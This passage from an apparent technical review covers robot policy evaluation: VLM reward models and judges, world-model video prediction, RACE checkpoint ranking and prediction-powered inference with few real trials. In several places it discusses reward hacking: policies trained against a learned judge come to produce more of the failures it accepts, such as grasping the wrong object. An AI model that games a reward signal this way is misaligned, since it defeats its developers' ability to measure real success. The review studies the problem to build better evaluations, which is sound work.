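*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an open VLM on annotated robot actions halved the number of failed actions it accepted as successful. GPT-6 Astra, the strictest model in the comparison, accepted 19 of 264. Fine-tuning can therefore make a judge stricter, but the test did not include training a policy against it. A policy trained that way could learn to produce more of the failures that the judge still accepts. Tian and colleagues suggest collecting failures that look like progress or completion, since these are most likely to earn a high score.

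### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

*RARM* gives no reward when its estimate of progress is uncertain. It compares the last few frames of an attempt with every part of one successful demonstration to find the closest match. The robot receives a reward only if the match is close enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match. The method sets how close a match must be by comparing parts of the demonstration with one another, so it needs no examples of failure.

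In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt received half as much total reward as the successful one with the confidence threshold, and almost 1.9 times as much without it. Removing the threshold also made policies worse on two simulated tasks, although setting it too high withheld useful rewards.

The table shows successes in 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, before training and after 90 training attempts with each reward.

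| Task | Before training | Correct success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM's advantage is large on the last two tasks. But the real-robot experiment did not include a version without the confidence threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from withholding uncertain rewards. The experiment also did not count wrong-object failures separately, though an attempt on a neighbouring drawer might look enough like the demonstration to pass the threshold.

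In *ProgAgent* (2026), training pulls the reward model's predictions for the policy's own attempts towards zero, with high uncertainty. This should limit the reward for unfamiliar failures, but it could also limit the reward for correct attempts that look unlike the demonstrations.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores, so that a policy has to score well on all of them. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but they do not test whether an ensemble prevents it on a robot. Their classifier for the stacking task combined three small networks, but they did not compare it with a single network.

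Wan and colleagues propose keeping some reward models out of training and using them to check the result. They would score the policy before and after training with both groups and calculate

(gain on the held-out models) / (gain on the training model).

A ratio near 1 means the improvement also shows up in the held-out models' scores, while a ratio near 0 suggests the policy has mainly learned to score well on the model it trained on.

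Checking one reward model with another, or combining their scores, depends on the models making different mistakes. In the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward 8B both scored wrong-object failures about the same as successes. If one supplied the reward and the other checked the result, the second would probably give high scores to many of the same failures. Averaging their scores or taking the lower one would not remove the problem either.

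### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Labels from the starting policy may become less useful as training produces new behaviour. Wan and colleagues likewise note that the error rates stated for calibrated cut-offs no longer hold once the attempts come from a different policy. They recommend labelling attempts from both the first and the last policy and comparing the reward model's error on each.

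Many methods adapt the reward model only once. *Event2Reward* (2026) adapts its reward model with 200 labelled trajectories for each group of ten simulated tasks, including 28 to 61 failures by the starting policy, then keeps it fixed. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a VLM judge on real attempts in the first round of training and reuses it in later rounds. Raising the probability required to report a success can make the judge stricter, but this would not help with a new failure that it scores as highly as a success.

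There is some evidence that updating the reward model repeatedly works better. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest attempts. On real robots, success rates were 8% to 12% higher than with a fixed reward model, using the same amounts of data and policy training. Wrong-object failures could still increase even if the success rate rises, so the new attempts would still need labels that distinguish types of failure.

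## Ranking policies from predicted video in place of physical trials

Recording new attempts by a policy normally requires running it on a robot. A world model can instead predict video of the attempts from a real image of the starting scene and the policy's actions, and a judge then scores that video.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, run this as a closed loop:

1. The policy receives the latest camera images, the instruction and the arm's position, and outputs a chunk of movements.
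2. Software works out where these movements would take the gripper.
3. The world model predicts the next frames from the gripper's path and the frames so far.
4. The policy receives the newest predicted frames and chooses its next movements. This continues for 30 seconds of video.
5. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, scores the result.

Since there is no real arm to measure, the software calculates the arm's position by adding up the commanded movements. The calculated position therefore keeps moving even when a real arm would have hit the table.

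Other studies replay the actions from a trial that a robot has already run. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both give their world models the first image of a real trial and the robot's recorded movements. This is a good test of the world model, because the predicted video should match the real one frame by frame. But it doesn't reduce the number of physical trials, and the policy never reacts to a predicted image.

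Replay may also reveal the outcome, because a policy that misses an object often tries again, and the recorded movements include the second attempt. OSCAR also receives a drawing of the arm that shows how far the gripper is open. If the drawing uses the opening measured on the real robot, fingers that close completely suggest a missed grasp, while fingers that stop early suggest a held object.

### False predictions and false verdicts

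A world model can show a cup rising with the gripper even when the gripper has closed just beside it. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes errors of this kind. An attentive judge might notice the gap between the fingers and the cup. But if the world model also shows the fingers around the cup, the video looks exactly like a success, and even a perfect judge will pass it.

If the world model completes more failed grasps for one policy than for another, it can reverse their order, just as a judge can by passing more of one policy's failures. The errors of an imperfect judge come on top of this. Let a be the share of real successes that the world model also shows as successes, and b the share of real failures that it shows as successes. For a policy with a true success rate of θ, the share of videos that show a success is

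v = θ · a + (1 − θ) · b.

The judge's errors then distort v in the same way. If the error rates are the same for two policies, prediction multiplies the gap between them by a − b, and scoring multiplies it again by the judge's Youden's J. With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and J = 0.6, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 8.4 points.

Researchers can measure the two errors separately by having the judge score real video with known outcomes, or by having people score predicted video. Most validation studies compare only the final scores with real results, so the two errors can cancel out unnoticed.

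### Comparisons with real robots

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team reported one of the larger comparisons in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They built their world model on Veo, Google's video generator, and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy checkpoints (copies of a policy saved during its development) on five tasks. If the trials were split evenly, each checkpoint would have about 200, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. They found that the world model predicted the checkpoints' relative performance in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

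Three studies from 2026 use policies that RoboArena's evaluators had already tested on real robots. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation and Pearson's r, which measures how closely predicted and real scores follow a straight line. The 95% intervals for r are rough and treat the policies as a random sample.

| Study | Policies | Predicted attempts | Actions | Judge | Pearson's r (interval) | Rank correlation |
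|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 | Chosen in response to predicted video | GPT-4o | 0.989 (0.94 to 0.998) | 0.970 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 540 | Replayed | GPT-5 | 0.983 (0.84 to 0.998) | 0.956 |
| Wu and Gao | 7 | 455 | Replayed | GPT-5 | 0.852 (0.28 to 0.98) | 0.750 |

Of these studies, only the first, by Jeon and colleagues, tested the pipeline that would replace the robot. They started from the opening images of RoboArena episodes and let each policy act on the predicted frames. Some failures on the real robot also appeared in the predicted video. For example, one policy chose the wrong object in both. The correlation improved as they added attempts, so a handful of predicted videos per policy would not have been enough.

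Tu and colleagues replayed 90 matched sessions, in which all six policies had attempted the same task. The success rates predicted by their world model, HF-WM, were off by an average of 2.41 percentage points, or about two attempts in 90. Wu and Gao used 65 sessions, chosen because the camera positions could be estimated well. To rank the policies, they had GPT-5 compare 1,365 pairs of predicted videos, each pair from the same session, and turned its choices into scores with a Bradley-Terry model.

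These three confirmations are not independent, because all the policies run on the same type of robot and several appear in more than one study. The difference between the results of Tu and colleagues and those of Wu and Gao may also be due to chance, since the intervals overlap.

### How well judges score predicted video

Wu and Gao tested GPT-5 on 100 real RoboArena clips, half of them successes. Its labels matched the human labels on 78. It correctly labeled 45 of the 50 failures, a specificity of 0.90, but only 33 of the 50 successes, a recall of 0.66. Even if every predicted video were accurate, a judge with these error rates would estimate a 38% success rate for a policy that succeeds half the time. It would overrate policies that succeed less than about 23% of the time and underrate those that succeed more often.

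Yet the success rates predicted with OSCAR were off by only 1.73 points on average. Either the seven policies' true success rates were all fairly close to 23%, or errors in the predicted video offset the judge's strictness. In the second case, a better judge would make the estimates worse. The check used only real clips, so it can't show which explanation is right. Predicted video has its own flaws, such as objects that blur or change shape, and a judge may respond to these differently.

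Jeon and colleagues designed their scoring around such problems. Their world model often breaks down when the robot touches something, and the object may fall apart or turn into something else. A yes-or-no judge would count this as the policy's failure. They therefore had GPT-4o use a progress rubric that takes into account when the video went wrong:

| Score | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The task is complete |
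| 4 | The robot handles the right object but does not finish, or the video breaks down while it is handling it |
| 3 | The video breaks down at first contact |
| 2 | The robot approaches the object without touching it |
| 1 | The video breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

The rubric raised the rank correlation from 0.922 with yes-or-no scoring to 0.970, roughly the effect of correcting two swaps between neighbouring policies in the ranking. The choice of camera mattered more. GPT-4o judged progress only from the two fixed cameras and used the wrist camera to spot breakdowns. When it also used the wrist camera to judge success, the rank correlation fell to 0.862. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered Pearson's r from 0.989 to 0.944. The headline figures come from the best of several variants compared on the same eight policies, so they may be somewhat lower for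 new policies.

Because the rubric gives partial credit, a policy that always grasps the right object but never finishes the task can score 4 out of 5. The rubric may therefore fail to separate policies that differ mainly in the last step.

GPT-4o also scored videos too high. On about 100 predicted videos that Jeon and colleagues scored by hand, its scores averaged about one point above theirs, and it sometimes gave a 4 or a 5 when the scene had hardly changed. The scoring procedure may contribute to this, because GPT-4o scores each half of the video separately and the higher score counts, which gives it two chances to report a success that didn't happen. If the overscoring raises all policies' scores equally, neither correlation reveals it.

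Another option is to train a judge on predicted video. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B in *GigaWorld-1* on human scores from 0 to 3, where a score of 2 or higher means that the predicted outcome matches the real one. The judge gave exactly the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level on 99.2%. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a one-level error between 1 and 2 reverses the judgment of whether the outcomes match.

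A VLM that was prompted but not trained for the task did much worse at judging physical realism. Ma and colleagues compared automatic quality measures with human scores for world models entered in a public competition. Qwen3-VL's ratings of contact, force and friction had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores. A measure of background stability had an even lower correlation, −0.45, because a world model that ignores the actions and produces a still image scores high on it. Measures of whether objects keep their identity and whether the perspective is plausible had correlations of 0.88 and 0.86.

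They also found that a world model can produce good short clips and still be a poor evaluator. Over 40 seconds, small errors build up because each predicted segment is the starting point for the next. General-purpose video models often failed to keep the viewpoint or the identities of objects consistent. Long tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting something in and closing it, are therefore harder to evaluate this way than a single grasp.

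### What a high correlation over a few policies proves

Pearson's r is high whenever the predictions separate good policies from bad ones, even if they get the order of similar policies wrong. The table gives invented results for six policies.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 18% |
| C | 35% | 36% |
| D | 50% | 55% |
| E | 52% | 51% |
| F | 54% | 49% |

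Here r is 0.98 and the average error is 2.7 points, close to the figures that Tu and colleagues report. But the world model reverses the order of the best three policies, so it ranks D, the worst of them, first. This reversal shows up in Kendall's tau, which is only 0.6. Choosing D over F would lower the success rate by only four points, but a team that improves its policy in steps of this size would often keep the wrong version.

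Tu and colleagues' ranking was better than this. Their tie-corrected tau of 0.929 implies that 13 of the 15 pairs were in the right order and the other two involved ties. In one of these, the world model gave two policies the same success rate, while their real results differed by a single success in 90 sessions. Repeating the real trials could easily reverse that difference, so the study can't show whether the world model can rank near-equal policies. Reliably telling a 50% success rate from a 55% one would take about 1,560 physical trials of each policy.

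A laboratory usually chooses between checkpoints of one policy, which differ much less than policies from different developers. As with reward models, the correlation shrinks when the range of success rates is narrower. If the checkpoints' success rates vary a fifth as much as those of the six policies, a correlation of 0.983 typically falls to about 0.73, and if they vary a tenth as much, to about 0.47. The Veo study is more relevant to this choice because it compared checkpoints from the same family of policies, though it included only eight.

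Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones even when the video is inaccurate. Wu and Gao also trained a version of OSCAR that received the actions as numbers instead of as a drawing of the arm. Its videos consistently distorted the gripper, the arm's pose and the objects in the scene. Its predicted success rates still had a correlation of 0.867 with the real ones, against 0.852 for the accurate version, a meaningless difference with seven policies. The accurate version had the higher rank correlation, 0.750 against 0.643. The high correlation from distorted videos shows how little this measure reveals about individual attempts.

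### Predicted successes that never happened

World models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which include few examples of what happens after a missed grasp. Li and colleagues tested whether this makes policies look better in predicted video than they are. They used a simulator as the reference instead of a real robot so that they could obtain exact outcomes. Four VLAs made a total of 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. Two world models, DreamTrue and the older Ctrl-World, then predicted a video of each attempt from its first image and the recorded actions. People judged the videos without knowing which model or policy had produced them, so the results mainly reflect errors in the predictions.

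| World model | Successes predicted as successes | Failures predicted as successes | Average error in success rate | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 83 of 96 | 26 of 144 | 12.92 points | +5.42 points |
| DreamTrue | 85 of 96 | 12 of 144 | 7.08 points | +0.42 points |

Ctrl-World's videos showed success in 18% of the attempts that failed in physical trials, compared with 8% for DreamTrue, a difference of 10 points with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 17. Ctrl-World's overestimation of success rates was most visible where policies seldom succeeded. DreamTrue got almost one attempt in ten wrong, but its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel out, which leaves its bias close to zero.

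In the second stage of training DreamTrue, Li and colleagues altered recorded actions so that, for example, the gripper would miss, and generated videos of the results. No real video of these attempts exists, so they trained a VLM on human labels of visible defects and used it to reward DreamTrue for videos without defects. Three people who did not know which model had made each video then judged the results on 160 altered action sequences from real-robot recordings. The share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%. GE-Sim 2.0, another recent world model, reached 7.5% without this training, a difference of only two videos.

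The simulator experiment did not include DreamTrue without the second stage, so we can't tell from it how much that stage improved the success rates. The comparison with Ctrl-World may also favour DreamTrue, because DreamTrue had already trained on recordings from RoboTwin 2.0. The 24 success rates behind the averages come from different tasks as well as different policies, so DreamTrue's rank correlation of 0.937 across them partly reflects differences in task difficulty, which are easier to predict than differences between policies on the same task.

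Tu and colleagues report that existing world models predict failed attempts less accurately than successful ones, and conclude that the models are biased towards success. For example, when they used a second model to infer the robot's actions from OSCAR's videos, the inferred actions were 60% further from the true ones on failures than on successes. But the successes came from DROID, a dataset that OSCAR had trained on, while the failures came from other recordings, so unfamiliar scenes could explain part of the gap. HF-WM, which they trained on altered actions much as Li and colleagues did, was almost equally accurate on successes and failures. They did not test whether this training improved its ranking of policies.

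The instruction may also cause false successes. Tu and colleagues found that a world model given a text description may follow the text instead of the actions. If the text describes the robot putting the cup on the plate, the predicted video may show the cup there even if the gripper never held it. They therefore gave HF-WM the same neutral sentence for every robot video. Jeon and colleagues' world model receives no text.

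Prediction errors sometimes make a policy look worse rather than better. In some of Jeon and colleagues' videos, an object falls apart in the gripper, which can make a successful attempt look like a failure. This mainly affects policies good enough to reach the object. Errors in both directions tend to shrink the apparent gap between strong and weak policies.

False predictions may also limit the use of world models for choosing actions. Tu and colleagues used HF-WM to predict short videos of four candidate movements from the policy π0.5, and a simulated robot executed the candidate whose video Robometer scored highest. Success on 90 tasks rose only from 27.8% to 30.0%. The experiment does not show whether the predictions, Robometer's scores or a lack of better candidates limited the gain.

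### Ranking checkpoints without generating attempts

In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) show each checkpoint the images from successful recordings that it did not train on, and compare the actions it would take with the recorded ones. This requires no physical trials, world model or judge.

Simply averaging the differences would have the same weakness as training an action verifier on distance to the expert's action, because it ignores which deviations matter. RACE therefore sets a tolerance η for each moment, based on how much the recorded actions differ from one another in similar situations. If a checkpoint's action deviates by δ, its score for that part of the action is

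w = e^(−max(δ/η − 1, 0)).

Any deviation within the tolerance scores 1, and a deviation of twice the tolerance scores 0.37. RACE scores quantities such as movement and rotation separately, then combines these scores into a score p for each moment, giving extra weight to the worst.

RACE then multiplies the scores from the start of the recording up to each moment and averages these running products. A serious early mistake therefore lowers every later product, which makes sense because the real robot would no longer be where the recording shows it. Suppose a recording has ten moments. One checkpoint scores 0.2 on the third moment and 1 on the rest, while another scores 0.9 throughout. The first has the higher plain average (0.92 against 0.90), but the second has the higher average of running products (0.59 against 0.36), so RACE ranks the second higher.

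Kim and colleagues tested this distinction by adding two kinds of disturbance to one simulated policy. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered success by 4 points, and larger ones as the robot aligned a lid with a box lowered it by 40 points. The average error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, while RACE's score fell by 1% with the small disturbances and by 53% with the larger ones.

RACE was tested in simulation on 12 checkpoints from each of 80 training runs, and its rankings were compared with success over 200 attempts per checkpoint. With ten held-out demonstrations as the reference, RACE had an average rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary validation loss, which had a wide interval (0.01 to 0.93). With another policy's successful attempts as the reference, RACE still reached 0.79, while the validation loss fell to −0.10. RACE ranked the best checkpoint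 first in only 44% of runs but in the top five in 95%, so it is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

The real-robot test took 1,800 physical trials. It covered two types of policy on three tasks, with ten checkpoints for each combination and 30 trials per checkpoint. RACE's rankings agreed with real success better than the alternatives did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on one task, picking up an apple. But a success rate from 30 trials is typically off by up to 9 percentage points. The checkpoints also range from early to late in training, so some of the agreement may come from recognising the weak early ones. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of a rival measure.

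RACE also used different settings for each task. In simulation, its average rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69 when all tasks shared the same settings. If a laboratory has to tune the settings against known success rates, a new task will require some of the trials that RACE is meant to avoid.

Unlike a world model, RACE can't estimate how often a policy will succeed. Kim and colleagues also point out that it can't show whether a checkpoint would recover from a mistake or how it would behave in situations missing from the recordings. RACE could also miss wrong-object failures if the reference set mixes instructions, because it finds similar situations by comparing images and arm positions, not instructions. If some recordings of a cabinet show the robot opening the middle drawer and others the upper one, the tolerance could become wide enough to accept a movement towards either.

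## What the proxies save and how many real trials remain

A reward model replaces only the human labeling of a physical trial. The attempt still occupies the arm, somebody still has to reset the scene, and the hardware still wears. A training run can take thousands of attempts; the one in *CriticHack* took 5,040, though Luo and colleagues ran it in simulation rather than on a physical robot.

Labelling the whole run would take a person 42 hours at 30 seconds of viewing per attempt. The earlier figure of 28 hours assumed 20 seconds. The arm would move for 84 hours at one minute of motion per attempt, and resets would add another 42 hours if each took a person 30 seconds.

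| What is automated | Labelling | Robot motion | Resets by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 hours | 84 hours | 42 hours |
| Verdicts | None | 84 hours | 42 hours |
| Verdicts and resets | None | 84 hours, plus the robot's own resets | A few minutes a day |
| Verdicts, resets and execution | None | None | None |

The reward model saves the full 42 hours only if people would otherwise label the attempts from video. It saves less time if the person who resets the scene also records the outcome.

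Actual evaluations take more labour than these round numbers suggest. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA with other policies took more than 2,500 attempts and more than 100 hours of work. That is about 2.4 minutes per attempt for running the robot, resetting the scene and recording the result. At that rate, 5,040 attempts would take about 200 hours.

The cost of wear is harder to estimate. Zhou and colleagues used a WidowX arm that costs less than $3,500. After about eight hours of continuous work, its motors overheated and the measured success rate dropped, so the researchers now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

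### The computing that replaces the work

A judge that gives one short answer per video costs very little. Chen measured a median of 0.257 seconds per answer for RoboJev on an H100, which he prices at $2.69 an hour. Judging all 5,040 attempts would take 22 minutes and cost about a dollar, not counting the time to load and decode the videos.

Judges that write out their reasoning are much slower. The reward model in *SOLE-R1* (2026) reasons about every frame in turn and takes an average of 20 seconds per 20-frame video on one H100, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5 and slightly less for Gemini 3 Pro. Processing 5,040 such videos one after another would take 28 hours with SOLE-R1 and more than 250 with GPT-5. Several copies can work in parallel, but a robot that needs a reward during an attempt still has to wait for it. In Wu and colleagues' model, progress and completion scores take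 less than a second, but comparisons between two images take much longer because the model also writes an explanation. They suggest using comparisons only where knowing the order is worth the delay.

Checking predicted video for physical errors costs even more. The method in *RoboGaze* (2026) queries a VLM 7 to 14 times per clip, which costs $0.14 for clips under ten seconds and $0.31 for clips over thirty seconds. For 5,040 clips, that comes to about $700 to $1,560.

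To replace physical trials as well as human labels, a computer has to generate the robot's attempts. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA entirely inside a world model, with GPT-4o judging the predicted videos. Training took one to two days on four H200 GPUs. At Chen's price for the H100, which is cheaper than the H200, this would cost $260 to $520, excluding GPT-4o's fees and the cost of building the world model.

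Sharma and colleagues' world model removed the robot time from training, but they still needed a real robot to find out whether the training had worked. They ran 50 physical trials on each of four tasks, or 200 per policy. Success rose from 4% to 72% at putting an eggplant in a sink and from 40% to 58% at opening a drawer, but stayed at 62% for closing the drawer.

### Automating verdicts and resets

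AutoEval still runs trials on a real robot but automates the work around them. A fine-tuned VLM judges each attempt, and a second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, resets the scene. Software restarts failed motors and messages a person if the robot cannot recover by itself. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

In a 24-hour test on a drawer, one robot made about 850 attempts and people stepped in three times. Zhou and colleagues calculate that this reduces human time by more than 99%, from about 16 hours to three minutes. Their calculation counts one minute per intervention and excludes set-up. Including three hours of set-up lowers the first day's saving to about 81%, and the saving approaches 99% only if the same station runs for weeks. The attempts still take robot time, and at 850 a day, a run of 5,040 would occupy the station for six days.

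Over six policies and five tasks, with 50 attempts each, AutoEval's automatic results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.942 with human-run evaluation. The remaining errors can inflate a policy's success rate. In 3 of 50 attempts to put an eggplant in a sink, the reset failed and the judge wrongly recorded a success, which alone adds six percentage points. AutoEval also gives only yes-or-no verdicts and works only on tasks for which somebody has built a station.

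### Correcting a proxy with a few real trials

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many cheap scores with a few reliable ones. The cheap score, or proxy, can come from a judge, a simulator or a world model. Evaluators score many attempts with the proxy, measure its average error on a small random sample that also has real outcomes, and subtract that error. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i),

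where the first sum covers the N attempts that have only a proxy score f, and the second covers the n pairs of a real outcome Y and a proxy score. With reasonably large samples, the 95% interval is

μ̂ ± 1.96 √( s_f²/N + s_d²/n ),

where s_f² is the variance of the proxy scores and s_d² the variance of the differences Y − f.

Suppose a simulator predicts success in 60% of 2,000 attempts. A laboratory repeats another 100 simulated attempts on the real robot, with these invented results:

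| | Simulator predicts success | Simulator predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 42 | 2 |
| Real failure | 14 | 42 |

The simulator predicted 56 successes in the paired attempts and the robot achieved 44, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from the simulated rate of 60% gives a corrected rate of 48%, with an interval of 40% to 56%. The 2,000 simulated attempts alone would have given a much narrower interval, 58% to 62%, but centred on the wrong value.

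The 100 real trials alone would have given 44%, plus or minus 9.7 points. PPI reduces the margin to 7.8 points. Real trials alone would need about 156 to match that, so the simulator saves about 56. More simulation would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

### Why the saving is often modest

How much PPI saves depends on how well the proxy predicts individual attempts. If real and proxy results have the same variance s² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their differences is

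s_d² = 2(1 − ρ)s².

This variance is smaller than s² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the correction adds more noise than the proxy removes, and the laboratory would do better to ignore the proxy. A variant called a control variate gives the proxy less weight when it predicts badly, which ideally reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)s². The table shows the share of real trials that each method saves if simulation is unlimited.

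| Correlation between single attempts | PPI | Control variate, ideal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None (40% more trials needed) | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% |

World models' predictions have reached correlations of up to 0.99 with real results, but those correlations are calculated across the average scores of different policies. The correlation for single attempts by one policy can be much lower, because chance affects each attempt.

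The same formula gives the share of human labels a judge can save on recorded attempts. If half the attempts succeed and the judge errs equally often on successes and failures, the correlation equals Youden's J. RoboJev's J was 0.90 on the familiar robot, where PPI would therefore save roughly 80% of the labels, and 0.56 in unfamiliar laboratories, where it would save roughly 12%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested PPI on a real Franka arm. Their method, SureSim, uses a physics simulator as the proxy. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They compared real and simulated attempts to pick up the objects and put them down, giving partial credit for a grasp.

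| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on a tomato, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Fine-tuned π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Fine-tuned π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows involve the same policy and simulator. The fourth position was hard in reality and in simulation, so the simulator could predict many of the failures there. At the other positions, π0 usually succeeded, and the simulator could not predict which attempts would fail.

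At a correlation of 0.72, the simple formula gives a saving of 44%. SureSim saves less, partly because its intervals are valid even for small samples and must allow for a wider range of possible differences. Badithela and colleagues also tried a control variate in a test with two simulators. The control variate's intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have, and adding simulated attempts could make this worse.

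A 25% saving in physical trials may not justify building a simulator. The diffusion policy's 60 paired results, one per object, took 300 physical trials, and the same precision without simulation would have taken about 400. At 2.4 minutes per trial, the 100 trials saved amount to four hours of work. Building the simulated scene, calibrating the cameras and checking the 3D models could easily take longer, so simulation makes sense mainly when a laboratory tests many policies in the same scene.

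PPI also needs many proxy results. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which proposes another way to combine real and simulated results, SureSim matched the new method and beat averaging the real trials alone when given far more simulated runs, for example 3,200 additional runs instead of 20.

### Why a correction expires

PPI subtracts the proxy's average error on one policy's attempts, and that error can change with the policy. Badithela and colleagues note that the spread of the differences depends on the policy, the task and the test conditions.

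In *CriticHack*, training on Robometer raised successes from about 17% to 27% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%. A hypothetical judge that passes 90% of successes, 90% of wrong-object failures and 5% of all other failures would give a success rate of 31% before training, 14 points too high, and 49% afterwards, 22 points too high. A laboratory that subtracted the original 14-point error from the new score would report a success rate of 35% instead of 27%, and a gain of 18 points instead of 10.

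Each new policy needs its own paired trials before any decision that depends on its success rate, even if the judge passed the check on the starting policy's attempts.

Even rankings from real robots can change after more training. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked five VLAs in physical trials, first without task-specific training and then after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task. Of the ten pairs of policies, four kept their order on the SO-101, three on the Franka and six on a two-armed robot. The tasks and the policies' starting versions also differed between the two rankings, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the change.

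### How to spend a small number of real trials

Proxies can rule out the weakest candidates before physical trials begin. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) recommends using simulation this way because it found that checkpoints that did better in simulation generally also did better on the robot. RACE, the method of Kim and colleagues, can also be used this way. At 30 physical trials per checkpoint, testing five checkpoints instead of twelve takes 150 trials instead of 360.

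The remaining trials are most useful where the proxy ranks candidates close together. A fixed number of trials per policy is wasteful here, because a large difference may be obvious early on. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, let evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A running total starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

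where r is each policy's result from 0 to 1 and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, set using earlier trials only. If the new policy is no better, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Evaluators can therefore check after every pair and declare the new policy better once the total gets there. With a constant stake of 0.5, eight wins in a row are enough.

On existing robot data, a test that could stop early required up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number. Scoring with partial credit distinguished the policies faster than yes-or-no scoring did. Small differences still take many trials to detect. If two policies remain tied when the trial budget runs out, a laboratory can choose the faster or gentler one.

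A search for new kinds of failure works best in scenes where mistakes are likely, such as a cabinet with similar drawers or a table with two red cubes, whereas PPI needs a random sample of the conditions of interest. Mixing the two kinds of trial without adjusting for how they were chosen would distort the estimated success rate. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies methods that use earlier results to pick the next camera position, table height and object position, using at most 100 real trials.

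A laboratory with two candidate policies and 240 trials could run 100 random paired trials with each policy and keep 40 for the search. At 2.4 minutes per trial, this would take about ten hours. With the proxy from the example above, the difference between the policies would be uncertain by about 11 points. A failure with a 5% chance of occurring in each search trial would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a 1% chance per trial would have a 33% chance. Evaluators can also watch the attempts that the reward model scored highest, which takes viewing time but no more robot time.

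Outcomes that affect safety should be tested in real trials even when the ranking is clear, because cameras do not record force and rare accidents can be lost in average scores. In RoboColosseum, evaluators stopped testing one fine-tuned policy after a single trial of a drawer task and another after nine trials of a microwave task, although they had planned 25 trials of each.

Proxies can help find unsafe behaviour before it reaches the hardware. Sharma and colleagues first ran their trained policies in the world model, partly to check that they were safe to test on the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team in which unsafe behaviour found in a simulated world also occurred on the real robot. Finding no unsafe behaviour in simulation is much weaker evidence about the real robot, since the world model may fail to predict an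 accident.

### How developers test policies now

Snyder and colleagues, who include staff of the Toyota Research Institute, call the allocation of limited evaluation resources "a major bottleneck" in improving robot policies. They report that evaluations of robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials, frequently without stating statistical uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues write that fully evaluating a single checkpoint can take several days.

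One response is to share the real trials among laboratories. Several of the earlier tests used human scores from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) as a reference. It began as a network of seven universities with the same type of Franka arm. Each evaluator chooses the scene and the task. A central server assigns two policies without naming them, and the evaluator runs both from closely matched starting conditions, scores their progress and says which was better.

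A laboratory earns one credit for each comparison it runs and can spend that credit on a comparison involving its own policy. Some institutions donate trials for researchers who have no robot. Before a new policy enters the pool, a trained evaluator tests it in a few scenes, ready to intervene if the policy might damage the arm.

The first study included 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from comparisons matched this complete test better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that letting evaluators choose scenes freely makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle.

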